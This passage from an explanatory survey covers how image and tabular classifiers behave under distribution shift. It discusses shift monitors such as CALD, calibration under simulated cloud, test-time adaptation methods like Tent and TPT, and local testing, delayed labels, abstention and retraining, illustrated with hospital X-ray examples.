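Other methods estimate accuracy itself. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) describes approaches based on the model's confidence, the distance between the old and new data, or the agreement between several classifiers. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues use confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 labelled images from the old setting correctly. The method finds the level, say 0.62, that the model's confidence exceeds on 900 of the 1,000 images. If the model's confidence exceeds 0.62 on 780 of 1,000 new images, the method estimates the new accuracy at 78%. Across several datasets and kinds of shift, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as earlier methods' estimates.

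Any method of this type can fail under concept shift. If the labels change but the images don't, the model's confidence stays the same, and so the estimate is still 78% however many labels have changed. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a less obvious case. At first, one feature completely determines the label. Later, a second feature, which the old model had no reason to use, makes some labels unpredictable, but the old model remains just as confident about those cases.

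CALD, a monitor for tabular foundation models by Nguyen and colleagues, is meant to detect harmful changes in the inputs, not pure label or concept shift. It briefly retrains the model's last part to contradict the model's original predictions on the new rows while still getting a small set of old, labelled rows right. These two aims conflict when the new rows resemble the old ones, so the loss on the labelled rows stays high. If the new rows are different, the model can do both, and the loss falls. CALD raises an alarm when the loss is lower than in 95% of trial runs on familiar data.

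Nguyen and colleagues compared monitors on 14 datasets. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven of the 14 did. The table averages their results over the harmful shifts and over the harmless ones.

| Monitor | Alarms when the shift is harmful | Silent when it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 17% |
| Model's confidence | 95% | 45% |
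| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |

MMD detected nearly every harmful shift but also raised an alarm for most of the harmless ones. On one set of income records, MMD always raised an alarm and CALD never did, although the model became 9.4 points more accurate after the shift. CALD's advantage over plain confidence is modest and depends on the underlying model. The team also used examples of the shifted data to choose CALD's learning rate for each dataset. A real user couldn't do this, but a fixed rate gave similar results on average.

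No monitor based only on features can match harm perfectly. If the correct label for each input stays the same and M is the set of inputs that the model gets wrong, then

change in error rate = q(M) − p(M)

where p(M) and q(M) are the shares of old and new inputs in M. If both are 10%, accuracy hasn't changed, even if the other 90% of inputs look completely different. A monitor that doesn't know which inputs belong to M may react to that difference.

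### Confidence under shift

Confidence-based estimates work best when the model remains calibrated in the new setting. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

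*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap for classifiers of satellite and aerial images built on 16 different encoders. On clear images, average accuracy was 84% and calibration error was about 0.04. Under simulated cloud, accuracy fell to 34% at the middle of five strengths and 15% at the highest, and almost every model became overconfident. At the highest strength, cloud covers the whole image, so low accuracy may be unavoidable, but a calibrated model's confidence would have fallen too.

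The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides a model's scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose T on clear, labelled images, and T above 1 makes the model less confident. For the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the calibration error at the middle cloud strength was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. Using a Gaussian process as the final layer roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

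Models that were better calibrated on clear images were not reliably better calibrated on cloudy ones. The rank correlation between calibration on clear images and calibration at the middle cloud strength was 0.07, or almost none.

### Adapting the model during use

Test-time adaptation changes a model during use with the unlabelled data it receives. The simplest version updates the model's normalisation statistics. Many networks contain layers that rescale each feature a by

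γ · (a − μ) / s + β

where μ and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and γ and β are learned. Suppose a new scanner lowers the feature by 4 in every image. Replacing μ with the mean of the new images cancels the change. But the mean also moves when the mix of patients changes. In a batch from a ward full of pneumonia patients, subtracting the new mean could remove part of a real sign of disease.

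*Tent* (2020) goes further and trains the model on its own uncertainty. For each new batch, it adjusts the model to lower the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when the model is certain. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), Tent changes only γ and β in the normalisation layers. This helps if the new images have made the model less certain but its leading guess is usually still right.

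If the guess is wrong, the same step makes the error worse. Suppose a model gives a healthy patient a 90% probability of pneumonia:

1. The model's score z is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. With two classes, the slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z · p(1 − p), or about −0.20.
2. A step of size 1 down this slope raises the score to 2.40 and the probability to 91.6%. Entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.287, so by its own measure the model has improved.
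3. Patients share the model's parameters. If the step raises every score by 0.20, another healthy patient's probability rises from 48% to 53%, which changes a correct all-clear into a false alarm.
4. The next step then pushes the second patient's probability higher too.

This calculation doesn't use the true diagnosis, so a model that gave every patient the same diagnosis with complete certainty would have the lowest possible entropy. Some later methods ignore uncertain images because adapting to them can hurt performance, according to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024). Ignoring them wouldn't have prevented the error above, because the model was confident.

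Self-supervised test-time training uses a second task with known answers. During the original training, a network might learn both to diagnose an X-ray and to recognise how far someone has rotated it, using the same early layers for both tasks. When a new X-ray arrives, the system rotates it by a known angle and adjusts the shared layers until the network recognises the angle. This requires planning before the original training, whereas Tent can adapt an existing model. The Tent paper points out that too much progress on the second task can interfere with the main one. Rotation would also be useless as a second task for tissue slides, which have no natural top.

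### A controlled comparison on CLIP

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 adaptation methods on the same CLIP model. The table gives the average accuracy for some of them. "Natural shifts" covers ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and "specialised subjects" covers datasets of car models, aircraft, flowers and similar classes.

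| Method | What it adapts | Natural shifts | Specialised subjects | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | 57.6% | 64.3% | 26.9% |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers, using selected images | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |
| TPS | The representation of each class | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | An estimate of class frequencies | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |

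The best method was different for each kind of shift, so a developer would have to know the shift to choose the right one. DeYO's lead on corrupted images makes sense because noise and blur alter the feature statistics that normalisation layers control. Two methods that worked reasonably well on natural shifts scored below 5% on corrupted images, about 21 points lower than unmodified CLIP.

Errors can also build up. The TPT method lowers entropy by adjusting the text prompt that CLIP compares with an image, and it normally resets the prompt after every image. When Huang and colleagues let the changes accumulate instead, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%. Resetting prevents this but discards anything useful from earlier images.

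More computation improved TPT's accuracy only a little. Increasing its adjustment steps per image from 1 to 20 raised accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% and took about 15 times as long. Using more altered copies of each image, still with one step, added 3.8 percentage points.

Lowering entropy also makes confidence less reliable. In *Prompting without Panic* (Hebbalaguppe, Kandar and colleagues, 2025), test-time prompt tuning (TPT) had an average calibration error of 11.7 percentage points, compared with 4.11 for a version designed to preserve calibration. A hospital that adapts a model this way and monitors its confidence could therefore mistake rising confidence for improvement while the error rate rises.

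Adaptation can fail on tabular data too. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of TabPFN built to cope with changes over time and found that it lowered accuracy on shifted data by an average of 1.4 points. They recommend running a monitor before adapting, partly to detect cases where the adaptation itself is the problem.

### Local tests, delayed labels, abstention and retraining

An alarm may come from a change in the population or from a repairable fault in the software that prepares the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. For example, the share of records without a blood-test result might rise from 5% to 25%. If software is losing results at random, the hospital can delete results at random from old, labelled records and measure the effect on accuracy. If the hospital is instead treating healthier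 patients who need fewer tests, it should give similar patients in the old records more weight. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of current accuracy and of the benefit of a repair.

Badea and colleagues recommend responding in a similar order. If features change but outputs do not, there is reason to check the scanner settings and image processing, but not to withdraw the model. Human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version requires further evidence, such as changed outputs or confirmed errors.

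A local test before use gives the most direct evidence, but it can require many patients when the disease is rare. At the second hospital in the pneumonia example, 1,000 consecutive X-rays would include about 30 patients with pneumonia. If the detector found 27 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share of pneumonia cases it finds would run from about 74% to 97%. Narrowing the interval to about six percentage points either side would take 100 patients with pneumonia, or some 3,300 X-rays with reliable diagnoses. The result would apply only until the patients, equipment or diagnostic rules changed.

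Delayed labels can reveal later changes, including concept shifts that monitors using only unlabelled data miss, but the detector keeps making errors while the hospital waits for them. The labels may also make the detector look more accurate than it is, because doctors are more likely to order further tests for patients it flags than for those it clears. Finding missed cases requires following up a random sample of cleared patients, which takes staff time and, for some tests, exposes healthy people to extra procedures.

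Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check for harm after an alarm with less labeling. They train a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones, and experts label the images that it most confidently identifies as new. If the model in use does badly on these, the shift may be harmful. But these are the most unusual images, so the model could do much worse on them than on the average new image.

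A model can also abstain, leaving its least confident predictions to a person. Lehmann and colleagues tested a 10% abstention rate on satellite and aerial images. The accuracy gain on the remaining images shrank to zero as the corruption grew stronger, because many of the wrong predictions had high confidence. They suggest using changes in the model's features to decide when to abstain, but didn't test this. The control experiment by Badea and colleagues suggests that this method could send people cases the model handles well, because features can change a great deal without affecting any prediction.

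Retraining can correct a concept shift if the hospital has enough labels that follow the new rules. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* describes keeping the old model instead and training a second one to predict when the first is right. This may give better warnings when the new labels have become partly unpredictable, but it doesn't correct the old model's answers. The earlier test results don't apply to a retrained model, so the hospital has to keep some newly labelled X-rays out of training to test the updated model and set its alarm threshold.
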